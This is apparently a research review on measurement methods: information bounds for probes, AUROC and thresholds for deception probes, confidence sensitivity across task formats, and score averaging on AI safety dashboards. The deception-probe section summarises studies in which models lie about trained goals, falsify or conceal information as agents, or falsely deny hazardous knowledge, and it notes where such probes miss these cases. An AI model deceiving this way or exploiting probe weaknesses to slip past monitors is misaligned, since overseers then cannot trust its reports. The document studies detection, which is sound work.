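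These counts correspond to shares of 37.2%, 36.6%, 14.1% and 12.0%. Multiplying each share by its surprise in nats and adding up gives the label entropy:

0.3679 + 0.3679 + 0.2766 + 0.2549 = 1.267

Four balanced letters would have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.386 nats. Using that value would have raised every bound by 0.119 nats, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They used 1.267 and reported negative bounds as zero. The table shows the negative values, along with two alternatives:

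| Version of the model | Probe accuracy | Loss (nats) | Bound with actual entropy | Bound assuming balance | Bound after simple recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.1% | 1.151 | 0.116 | 0.235 | 0.309 |
| Noise added in training | 66.0% | 1.307 | −0.040 | 0.079 | 0.253 |
| Image supervision dropped midway | 64.9% | 1.122 | 0.145 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Two-stage training | 50.2% | 1.954 | −0.687 | −0.568 | 0.027 |
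| Three-stage training | 48.7% | 1.935 | −0.668 | −0.549 | 0.011 |

Assuming balanced labels would have doubled the baseline's bound and made the second version's bound positive. It would have shifted all five bounds by the same amount, so their order wouldn't have changed, but a comparison with another benchmark would have been wrong.

The second version's reported bound of zero is odd, because the probe has 66.0% accuracy and always answering A gets only 37.2%. Zhang and colleagues think this probe's predictions are accurate but uncertain. Overconfidence is at least as likely, because each probe had 2,048 inputs and only about 153 training questions. Two of the other probes had losses above 1.386, which is the loss from giving every letter 25%.

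The last column replaces each probe's probabilities with a crude rule that gives the chosen letter a probability equal to the probe's accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other letters. This rule is slightly optimistic because the accuracies come from the same questions. But with it, the second version's bound rises to 0.253 nats, 20% of the label entropy, and exceeds the third version's. Researchers should therefore recalibrate probes before comparing them by information, or they will partly be comparing the probes' calibration.

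Zhang and colleagues also ran a random-label control, but they gave each question its own random letter. No question is in both the training and the test data, so memorizing the letters can't help. Any probe should score about 25% on this control, so it can't show how much a probe can memorize.

### Deception and honesty probes

Probes for deception and similar behaviors usually have two labels, so the number of outcomes can't explain why their scores differ. Researchers mostly report AUROC or recall at a fixed false positive rate, and neither depends on the base rate. But the labels, negative examples and thresholds still vary between datasets.

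Even the label "deceptive" can mean different things in different datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested deception probes on two datasets. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples contain identical answers, and only the background information in the prompt makes an answer a lie. In Roleplaying, the prompt is the same and the answers differ. A probe that responded only to the wording of answers could do well on Roleplaying, but its AUROC on AI Liar would be 0.5.

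Some labels may also be wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to make a false statement is only lying if it still believes the opposite. They examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found little evidence of such beliefs in most of them. They then trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies. Chance is 0.50 in both cases, so a difference in scale doesn't explain the drop.

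The same probe can therefore get very different scores on different datasets. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a standard deception probe on ten datasets, and its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the relevant information, but the standard probe had learned a distinction that didn't transfer to every dataset.

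Some of these scores are also imprecise. One dataset has 878 honest responses but only 22 deceptive ones, so an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.12.

An AUROC far below 0.5 means a probe separates the classes but in the wrong direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports values of 0.13 and 0.14 for logistic regression probes on cases where a model falsely denies having hazardous knowledge. Reversing the scores would give 0.87 and 0.86, but a user would have to know beforehand that the direction was wrong.

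Moustafa and colleagues also report recall at a fixed threshold of 0.5, without the false positive rate. One probe had a recall of 0.76 on a dataset where its AUROC was 0.31, and 0.10 on another where its AUROC was 0.56. On the first dataset, the probe probably flagged an even larger share of the honest answers, so its higher recall doesn't show better detection. Bajwa and Poesio warn that no threshold is comparable between different kinds of probes, or between the training data and new data.

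Holding the false positive rate constant helps only if researchers set the threshold correctly. An earlier deception probe had a reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and recall fell to 73.2% after they corrected it. Small datasets are also an obstacle. AI Liar has 27 honest examples, so one false alarm gives a false positive rate of 3.7%, and a limit of 1% allows none.

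The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a negative. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. But the false positive rate is per neutral turn, while recall is per run. If errors were independent, a harmless run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% threshold.

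*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses negatives that are much closer to its positives. The positives are lies that models told about a goal they had acquired in training, and the negatives are the same models' honest denials of other goals. With the false positive rate nominally limited to 2%, three detection methods caught a median of 39% to 43% of the lies. The actual rates were between 0.7% and 1.8%, so even these results weren't all measured at the same false positive rate. The 56.8% in *AgentDecept* doesn't show that its probe is better, because the negatives and the unit of counting are different.

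### Probes trained on a few positives

Real examples of misaligned behavior may be rare, so Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with only 1 to 10 positives. They compared training sets that had many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) with balanced ones. The table shows how much the extra negatives helped, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC:

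| Task and number of positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Dishonesty, 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Spam, 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty, 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

With few positive examples, extra negatives improved both dishonesty detection and spam detection, whether measured by AUROC or recall. Dishonesty detection gained more in AUROC but spam detection gained more in recall, so the results don't show which task benefits more. The improvement didn't clearly carry over to new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email-spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

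The test sets were balanced so that class imbalance wouldn't skew the results. Balancing wasn't necessary for AUROC or for recall at a fixed false positive rate, and more negatives would have made the threshold for a 1% false positive rate more precise.

### Converting every task to yes/no labels

Another way to compare label sets is to turn each into yes/no questions, such as "is this word a noun?" Every task then has two outcomes and a chance AUROC of 0.5, and researchers can measure recall at the same false positive rate on every task.

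Accuracy still isn't comparable, however. Suppose the 17-label probe with 60% accuracy spreads its errors evenly over the other 16 labels. It then labels 60% of nouns correctly and mislabels 2.5% of other words as nouns. Its accuracy on the noun question is therefore 95%, which is higher than the true/false probe's 90% but only one point above the 94% that always answering "no" would get. Its balanced accuracy is 79%, which again puts it below the true/false probe.

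Converting a 17-label part-of-speech task to a yes/no question, such as whether a word is a noun, also discards information. If the labels are balanced, they have an entropy of 4.09 bits, while the answer to the noun question has 0.32. A good score on that question doesn't show whether the probe can tell verbs from adjectives. Asking a separate question about each label recovers some of this information, but the average score still won't show which labels the probe confuses.

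Merging several labels into one "yes" creates a different problem, because the most common label can dominate the score. When *AgentDecept* combined falsification, concealment and equivocation into a single target, AUROC was 0.943 instead of 0.979, and recall at a 2% false positive rate was 35.9% instead of 56.8%. Most of the positives were still falsification, so the combined score is weak evidence of how well the probe detects concealment or equivocation.

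The mix of positives affects AUROC in the same way as the mix of negatives. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 for falsification and 0.70 for concealment would score 0.92 if 80% of the positives were falsification, and 0.76 if 20% were. The same detector can therefore have different AUROCs on two datasets labeled "deception", even if each type of deception is as easy to detect in one dataset as in the other.

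Merging label sets may also produce worse probes. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture, and the mixture never gave the best result. Natarajan and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721 with the best general-purpose probe, and to 0.797 by choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset. The 0.797 is too optimistic because they chose the probes using the test results. But part of the advantage is probably real. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

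## Does confidence separate right from wrong answers equally well on every task format?

AUROC measures confidence sensitivity as the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on the base rate, which here is the model's accuracy, but it does depend on what share of the right answers are lucky guesses rather than things the model knew. Lucky guesses are more common when there are fewer options, so AUROC on a yes/no test may not be comparable with AUROC on a ten-option test.

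### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions on a test, guesses blindly on the rest, and knows which are which. It reports high confidence in the answers it knows and low confidence in every guess. Its self-knowledge is perfect, because nobody can predict which blind guesses will turn out right.

With two options, 100 answers consist of 50 known ones, 25 lucky guesses and 25 wrong guesses. Two-thirds of the right answers are known and always have higher confidence than the wrong answers. The other third are lucky guesses, which tie with the wrong answers. AUROC is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83. With K options, AUROC is (K + 0.5)/(K + 1).

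| Options (K) | Accuracy | Lucky guesses among right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 20% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 55% | 9% | 0.95 |
| Open question | 50% | 0% | 1.00 |

In every row, someone who accepts only the high-confidence answers keeps half of the answers, and all of those are right. AUROC is lower with fewer options only because more of the rejected answers happen to be right.

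The share of correct answers that are lucky guesses also depends on how much the model knows. *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* (Vuorre and Metcalfe, 2021) describes two students who take a ten-question test with four options per question. One knows two answers, the other knows six, and both know exactly which ones they know. With average luck, the first student gets two of eight guesses right and the second gets one of four. Their AUROCs would be 0.75 and 0.93, so the student who knows more also seems to have better self-knowledge.

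This could explain why studies often find that students with higher scores are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Vuorre and Metcalfe found this link in six sets of four-option mathematics tests. They then simulated students whose self-knowledge was unrelated to their mathematical knowledge. Guessing alone created a link between test scores and measured self-knowledge, and the real link was not significantly stronger than the simulated one in any of the six sets.

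In a direct test, 100 people answered 120 general-knowledge questions by either choosing between two options or typing an answer, and the format was assigned at random. The results correspond to an average AUROC of about 0.85 for typed answers and 0.69 for two options, although people presumably knew the same amount in both formats. Accuracy was 41% for typed answers. People who knew 41% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 70.5% right with two options, close to the actual 72%.

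The format also changed whether people looked overconfident. Average confidence was 8 points above accuracy for typed answers and 7 points below it for questions with two options. These gaps are rough because people set their confidence on a slider without percentages.

Treating low-confidence answers as blind guesses is a simplification. Vuorre and Metcalfe cite an earlier study of five-option exam questions in which low-confidence answers were right less than 20% of the time, which is worse than blind guessing, perhaps because some wrong options were especially tempting. In their own mathematics data, the weakest third of students got 24.6% of their lowest-confidence answers right, almost exactly the chance level. The strongest third got 40% right, so they must have drawn on partial knowledge for many of these answers.

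### Sensitivity and the number of alternatives

Signal detection theory allows for partial knowledge. Imagine that each option on a question produces a feeling of being right, and that the strength of this feeling varies randomly along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average strength is 0 for wrong options and d' (pronounced "d-prime") for the right one. A person who always picks the option with the strongest feeling is right with probability

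P = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that a given wrong option produces a feeling weaker than x. The right option must produce a stronger feeling than all K − 1 wrong options, so accuracy falls as K grows even if d' stays the same. This calculation assumes that the feelings are independent (R Documentation, *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*).

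The standard table comes from Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, who replaced an older table that was sometimes wrong in the first decimal place. It gives these values:

| Options (K) | Accuracy when d' = 1 | The same, corrected for chance | d' needed for 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.27 | 2.09 |

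As with the elimination model, correcting for chance isn't enough, and d' is the better measure when knowledge is graded. Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, gives an approximation for 2 to 11 options:

d' ≈ (0.86 − 0.085 ln(K − 1)) × ln((K − 1)P / (1 − P))

A second formula by Smith also covers longer lists, so it can be applied to Lee and Son's experiment, in which models looked for the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error. The next table shows each model's predicted accuracy with 100 sentences, based on the d' calculated from its accuracy with four.

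| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | d' | Predicted accuracy, 100 options | Actual accuracy, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 3.7 | 87% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 3.3 | 77% | 71.7% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 2.7 | 57% | 21.2% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 2.4 | 46% | 56.6% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2% | 1.9 | 31% | 14.0% |

The predictions for the two Gemini models are close to their actual accuracy, so their lower accuracy on the long lists is roughly what a constant ability would produce. HyperCLOVAX-Think and EXAONE fall far below their predictions. They are also the two models that favored sentences near the start of the list, a bias the theory doesn't allow for.

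Even two tasks with two possible answers can differ. On a yes/no task, a person sees one item at a time, and d' is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. A spam filter with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false positive rate has a d' of 1.68. If d' is 1, someone who favors neither answer is right 69% of the time on a yes/no task. When both alternatives appear side by side and exactly one is right, the same person is right 76% of the time.

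### Meta-d' and M-ratio

On a yes/no task, the person compares the strength of the signal with a cutoff and says "yes" above it and "no" below it. A signal far from the cutoff is more likely to give a right answer than one close to it. An ideal observer bases confidence on this distance and loses no information. For ideal observers who favor neither answer, d' determines both accuracy and AUROC:

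| d' | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. Suppose someone is right 84% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 2, but their confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66. An ideal observer with a d' of 1 would have the same AUROC, so the person's meta-d' is 1. In practice, researchers fit meta-d' to the full pattern of ratings. Dividing meta-d' by d' gives the M-ratio, which is 0.5 in this example. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the information available for the decision.

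Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, call M-ratio a gold standard but list problems with it. People who use higher confidence ratings can get higher M-ratios. Mixing easy and hard questions can also inflate M-ratio, because people can lower their confidence whenever a question looks hard. This matters for language models because most benchmarks mix questions of different difficulty.

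M-ratio also assumes graded knowledge, so it fails on the lucky-guess example even with two options. An ideal observer with graded knowledge and 75% accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.71, but the model in the example has 0.83. Because the model never gives high confidence to a wrong answer, no finite meta-d' fits its ratings. The best possible AUROC at a given accuracy therefore depends on whether knowledge is graded or all-or-nothing.

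### How 17 measures depend on difficulty

A good measure of self-knowledge shouldn't change just because a task becomes easier. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on three datasets (20, 466 and 484 participants) in which people made two-choice judgments about what they saw and rated their confidence. The table gives the average change from the hardest to the easiest condition, in standard deviations.

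| Type of measure | Number of measures | Change when the task is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted, such as AUROC and meta-d' | 5 | +1.34 to +2.95 |
| Observed value divided by the value expected from d', such as M-ratio | 5 | −0.39 to −0.11 |
| Observed value minus the expected value | 5 | −0.58 to −0.30 |
| Estimates from models of how noise affects confidence | 2 | −0.29 and +0.06 |

AUROC rose by 2.29 standard deviations and M-ratio fell by 0.18. Dividing by the expected value therefore removes most of the effect of difficulty but slightly overcorrects, and subtracting overcorrects more. The measure with the smallest change, +0.06, was also much noisier than the others, which makes any effect look smaller when measured in standard deviations.

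Rahnev concludes that M-ratio is still a good default, but it becomes unstable when d' is close to 0, because d' is its denominator. Rahnev recommends using tasks with a d' above 1 (about 69% accuracy) and at least 100 trials per person. Individual scores are also unstable over time. Even with 400 trials, the day-to-day reliability of M-ratio was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect.

These results are strong evidence that AUROC changes with difficulty. They don't show how any of the measures changes with the number of options, because every task had two options. Most of the 17 measures can't be used with more than two.

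### Three language models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied M-ratio to three language models from 2025. The models had to detect a missing "the", judge whether a text was positive or negative, and judge whether a sentence came from speech or writing. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials on the first task and 10,000 on each of the others.

| Model | Task | d' | AUROC | M-ratio |
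|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
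| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

DeepSeek's AUROC falls sharply between the first task and the third, but its M-ratio hardly changes, so the decline comes mostly from the task being harder. GPT-5's M-ratio is also stable. Mistral's falls from 0.90 to 0.69, which suggests that its confidence reflects less of the available information on the harder tasks.

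AUROC and M-ratio can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 versus 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 versus 0.77).

AUROC varies here partly because of difficulty and partly because of how the models used the confidence scale. They used all five ratings on the positive/negative task but concentrated on fewer ratings on the other two, which creates more ties. GPT-5's meta-d' of 2.00 on the speech/writing task would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80 with finely graded confidence, but the actual AUROC was 0.73. M-ratio is less affected because the fit takes the rating levels into account.

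M-ratio is clearly better than AUROC for comparing two-choice tasks. Servajean and Servajean say that researchers can also apply M-ratio to open questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories, but warn that its assumptions may not hold there.

### M-ratio on open questions

Cacioli tried this in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 open questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, settings that control how random its output is, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer.

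An open question doesn't have two possible answers divided by a cutoff, so the early version used right and wrong answers as the two categories and confidence as the signal. But d' and meta-d' then both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in the same data, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction, whether or not the confidence is informative.

The M-ratios still differed slightly between models, but for an unrelated reason. Confidence varied more among right answers in some models and more among wrong answers in others. Ranking the models by this difference in spread gave almost the same order as ranking them by M-ratio (a correlation of 0.95).

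In July 2026, Cacioli replaced M-ratio with normalized information about correctness:

information ratio = (H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)) / H(correct)

This ratio is the information confidence provides about correctness, divided by the entropy of correctness. The same calculation applies to probes, with activations in place of confidence and the probe's label in place of correctness. The ratio is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if you can always tell from the confidence whether the answer is right. To estimate it, the paper sorts the confidence values into eight bins, then subtracts the average estimate over 2,000 random shuffles of the data because chance patterns make the raw estimate too high.

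The new measure changed the main finding. On TriviaQA, Mistral, the least accurate model at 43%, now had the most informative confidence, with a ratio of 0.33. Gemma-2, the most accurate at 60%, had the least informative confidence, with a ratio of 0.14. Across all four models, the rank correlation between accuracy and information was −1.00. Cacioli was cautious about this result because a better model's remaining errors may be harder to recognize.

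The explanation turned out to be the scoring program, which required a close match with a reference answer and so could reject a right answer inside a longer sentence. This penalized the wordiest model most. After a correction, the correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions (0.00), and the paper withdrew the claim. Mistral's results changed most. On history and politics questions, its ratio fell from 0.31 to 0.19, while the other models' ratios moved by no more than 0.02.

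Scoring errors can add noise and also inflate measures of confidence sensitivity. If wordy answers tend to have lower confidence and the program often marks them wrong, confidence will seem to predict correctness when it partly predicts wordiness. The corrected scores still contain errors. In a check of 630 more answers, 18.4% of those the new program rejected were right, and this rate still varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

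The filtering results became clearer after the correction. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised the Llama-3 base model's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma-2 gained less, rising from 62.7% to 80.1%. The four models rank in the same order by this gain, by information ratio and by AUROC, so in this study the new measure, information ratio, led to the same conclusions as AUROC.

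### The information ratio and lucky guesses

Values of the information ratio aren't necessarily comparable across formats, even though it can be calculated for any of them. In the lucky-guess example with two options, accuracy is 75%, so H(correct) is 0.811 bits. High confidence removes all uncertainty for half of the answers. Low confidence leaves one bit of uncertainty for the other half, because those guesses are equally likely to be right or wrong. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so confidence provides 0.311 bits of information.

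| Options (K) | H(correct), bits | Information from confidence, bits | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.384 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| Open question | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio varies across rows even more than AUROC does, although the model's self-knowledge is perfect in every row. The ratio also depends on how many answers the model knows. With four options, it is 0.33 for a model that knows 20% of the answers and 0.73 for one that knows 80%, even if both know exactly which ones they know.

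Dividing by H(correct) adjusts for how common right answers are, but it can't adjust for how many of them were lucky guesses. H(correct) is the same for a model that knows 75% of the answers to open questions and one that knows 50% of the answers to yes/no questions and guesses the rest.

### Adjusting for luck

One remedy is to model the guesses explicitly. On a test with K options, blind guessing produces one right answer for every K − 1 wrong ones. If all wrong answers come from blind guesses, the share of right answers that are lucky is

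L = (1 − accuracy) / ((K − 1) × accuracy)

Lucky guesses have the same confidence as wrong answers on average, so they contribute an AUROC of 0.5. The highest AUROC that perfect self-knowledge can achieve is therefore 1 − L/2:

| Accuracy | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

This limit matters most on two-option tests and when accuracy is low. For a model with 90% accuracy on a four-option test, lucky guesses lower AUROC by at most 0.02.

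The same reasoning gives an adjusted AUROC:

adjusted AUROC = (AUROC − L/2) / (1 − L)

The adjusted value is 1 in every row of the lucky-guess example. The adjustment also works fairly well on Vuorre and Metcalfe's general-knowledge experiment. Accuracy on the two-option questions was 72%, so L is 0.39 and the adjustment raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.81, much closer to the 0.85 for typed answers.

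The adjustment depends on the assumption that people guess blindly when they don't know the answer. They will guess right more often than this if they can rule out some options, and less often if some wrong options are especially tempting. When accuracy is close to chance, L is close to 1, so small errors in the estimates can change the result greatly.

Another way to identify lucky guesses is to ask the same question several times with the options in a different order each time. Suppose an answer counts as right only if the model gets it right three times in a row. In the two-option example, one guess in eight would pass, and AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 0.94. This doesn't work if a model keeps choosing the same option for a bad reason, because its guesses are then not independent.

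Using one format for every task removes the effect of the number of options, but not of accuracy. On four-option tests, AUROC can reach at most 0.83 at 50% accuracy and 0.98 at 90%, even with perfect self-knowledge. If every task is a two-choice decision and accuracy is well above chance, M-ratio can adjust for most of the difference in difficulty.

Open questions almost eliminate lucky guesses. In the general-knowledge experiment, the correlation between accuracy and confidence sensitivity was 0.28 with two options but only 0.12 (not statistically significant) with open questions. But open answers are harder to score, and scoring errors in Cacioli's early results were large enough to create a false finding. Researchers who use this format should have people check a sample of the scores for each model, including answers the program marked wrong.

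## Where have safety dashboards averaged numbers on different scales?

A safety dashboard lists several AI models, scores each on several tests and usually averages the scores, even if the tests have different ranges or chance levels. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index and Stanford's HELM Safety both publish the scores for each test, so anyone can recalculate the averages on other scales. In the tables below, rescaling hardly changes the rankings, while missing scores distort them more.

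### What rescaling does to an average

Correcting a column for chance means subtracting the chance level, c, from each score and dividing the result by 1 − c. The subtraction lowers every model's score by the same amount, so only the division can change how models rank by average. Dividing widens the gaps between models in that column, which keeps their order within the column but gives the column more weight in the average.

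For a test with three options, c is 1/3 and the differences grow by a factor of 1.5. If the test is one of five columns, its share of the total weight rises from 20% to 27%, and each other column's share falls to 18%.

When the average covers five columns, this correction adds a tenth of two models' gap on the three-option test to the difference between their averages. Two models whose averages differ by 0.01 therefore swap places only if the lower-ranked one leads by more than 0.10 on that test.

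Equal weights don't mean equal influence, however. If all models score about the same on a test, that column hardly affects the ranking.

### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, runs its own tests on AI models. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the CAIS Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The newsletter mentions no rescaling. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, reproduces the columns of test scores as of 15 May 2026, and the published Risk Index is their plain average.

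| Test | What a higher number means | Range across models | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | More attacks on the model succeed | 41.5–90.9 | 0 if it refuses everything |
| Virology Capabilities Test | It refuses fewer hazardous questions | 42.3–100 | 0 if it refuses everything |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Confidence is further from accuracy | 28.1–80.5 | Near 0 or above 95, depending on stated confidence |
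| MASK | It lies more under pressure | 9.9–58.6 | 0 if it never answers |
| Machiavelli | It deceives more in text-based games | 52.0–66.1 | No figure given |
| TextQuests | It does more harm in text adventures | 3.9–26.2 | No figure given |

The scores in all six columns fall between 0 and 100, but the columns have no common chance level. Chance is the wrong baseline for most of them, because a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything.

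The newsletter offers "apples-to-apples comparisons" of models on the same evaluations. Scores within a column are comparable in this way because CAIS gives the models the same test. The claim doesn't cover comparisons between columns, such as whether ten points of miscalibration are as bad as ten points of deception.

The next table recalculates the index in three ways. "Same range" rescales every column so that the best of the seven models with complete scores gets 0 and the worst gets 100.

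| Model | Published index | Without miscalibration | Same range | Five shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 21 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 32 | 42.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 48.0 | 37 | 38.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 58 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 56.3 | 53.8 | – | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 59.2 | 63 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 60.9 | 70 | 54.1 |
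| Mistral Large | 69.3 | 67.0 | 95 | 64.9 |

Rescaling the columns to the same range quadruples the weight of Machiavelli relative to the virology test, but the seven models stay in the same order. Dropping the miscalibration column doesn't change the order either, although GLM and Qwen end up almost tied.

Qwen's published rank is wrong because it has no red-teaming score, so its index averages five tests while the others average six. Red teaming was a hard test, on which the other seven models averaged 71.7 (lower is better), so Qwen benefits from the missing score. On the five tests that all eight models took, Qwen falls from fifth place to seventh. If it had a red-teaming score, it would have come fourth with a score below 45.5 and seventh with one above 79.8.

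The choice of tests also affects the top of the ranking. Leaving out red teaming moves Grok ahead of GPT-5.5. Leaving out virology instead cuts Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 from 7.5 points to 0.6.

### How accuracy lowers the miscalibration score

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by CAIS, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer. Blind guessing would therefore get at most about 5% right, so the number of options hardly matters compared with accuracy.

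The models state their confidence from 0% to 100%, and the column shows the root mean square calibration error. This is like ECE, except that it squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more. If a model claims 90% confidence on every answer, its confidence is useless for finding mistakes whatever its accuracy, but its calibration error is 85 points at 5% accuracy, 50 points at 40% and 10 points at 80%.

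The HLE paper's results show the same effect:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy plus error | Error divided by share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94 | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 | 67% |

A model's average confidence can't exceed the sum of its accuracy and its root mean square error, because that error is at least as large as its average overconfidence. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the error fell by 16 points and accuracy rose by 17, so the newer model was probably no less confident. GPT-5's error is much lower than its accuracy alone would explain, so it was less confident.

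Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger test in *HLE-Verified*. They checked the exam, corrected many faulty questions and answers, and ran the same models on the text-only questions of both versions. On average, accuracy rose by 9.0 points and calibration error fell by 8.9 across the seven models in their results table. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, rose from 33% to 43%, and its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. The models hadn't changed, so about nine points of their original calibration error came from flaws in the exam. Those nine points would add 1.5 points to a six-test average.

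Two models can also have the same error but different levels of confidence. On the original questions, Zhai and colleagues measured an error of 56 for both Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini was right 40% of the time and DeepSeek 25%, so their average confidence was at most 96% and 81%, respectively. If both were close to those limits, Gemini was about 15 points more confident, but its error was the same because it was also 15 points more accurate.

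Question selection raised the errors of earlier models. The organizers kept a question only if several leading models failed it or, on multiple choice, did worse than guessing. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On an exam of only those 100 questions, it would have 0% accuracy and a calibration error of 90 points. The scoring instructions also set the confidence to 100% when an answer doesn't include one, which makes a formatting failure look like overconfidence.

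The Future of Life Institute justifies the six CAIS tests partly by their low correlation with general capabilities. The miscalibration column doesn't fit that description well. Accuracy and calibration error have a correlation of −0.88 across the eight models in the main results of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and −0.71 across the seven in *HLE-Verified*. These samples are small, but the arithmetic also implies a negative correlation.

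The effect will grow as accuracy rises. The highest HLE accuracy on the CAIS dashboard was 38.3% on 2 February 2026, according to the Good Judgment Open forecasting question *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Suppose GPT-5's accuracy rose from 25% to 60% while its calibration error stayed at 67% of its share of wrong answers. Its miscalibration score would fall from 50 to 27, and its Risk Index would improve by 3.9 points. Three of the seven gaps between neighboring models in the May 2026 ranking are smaller than that.

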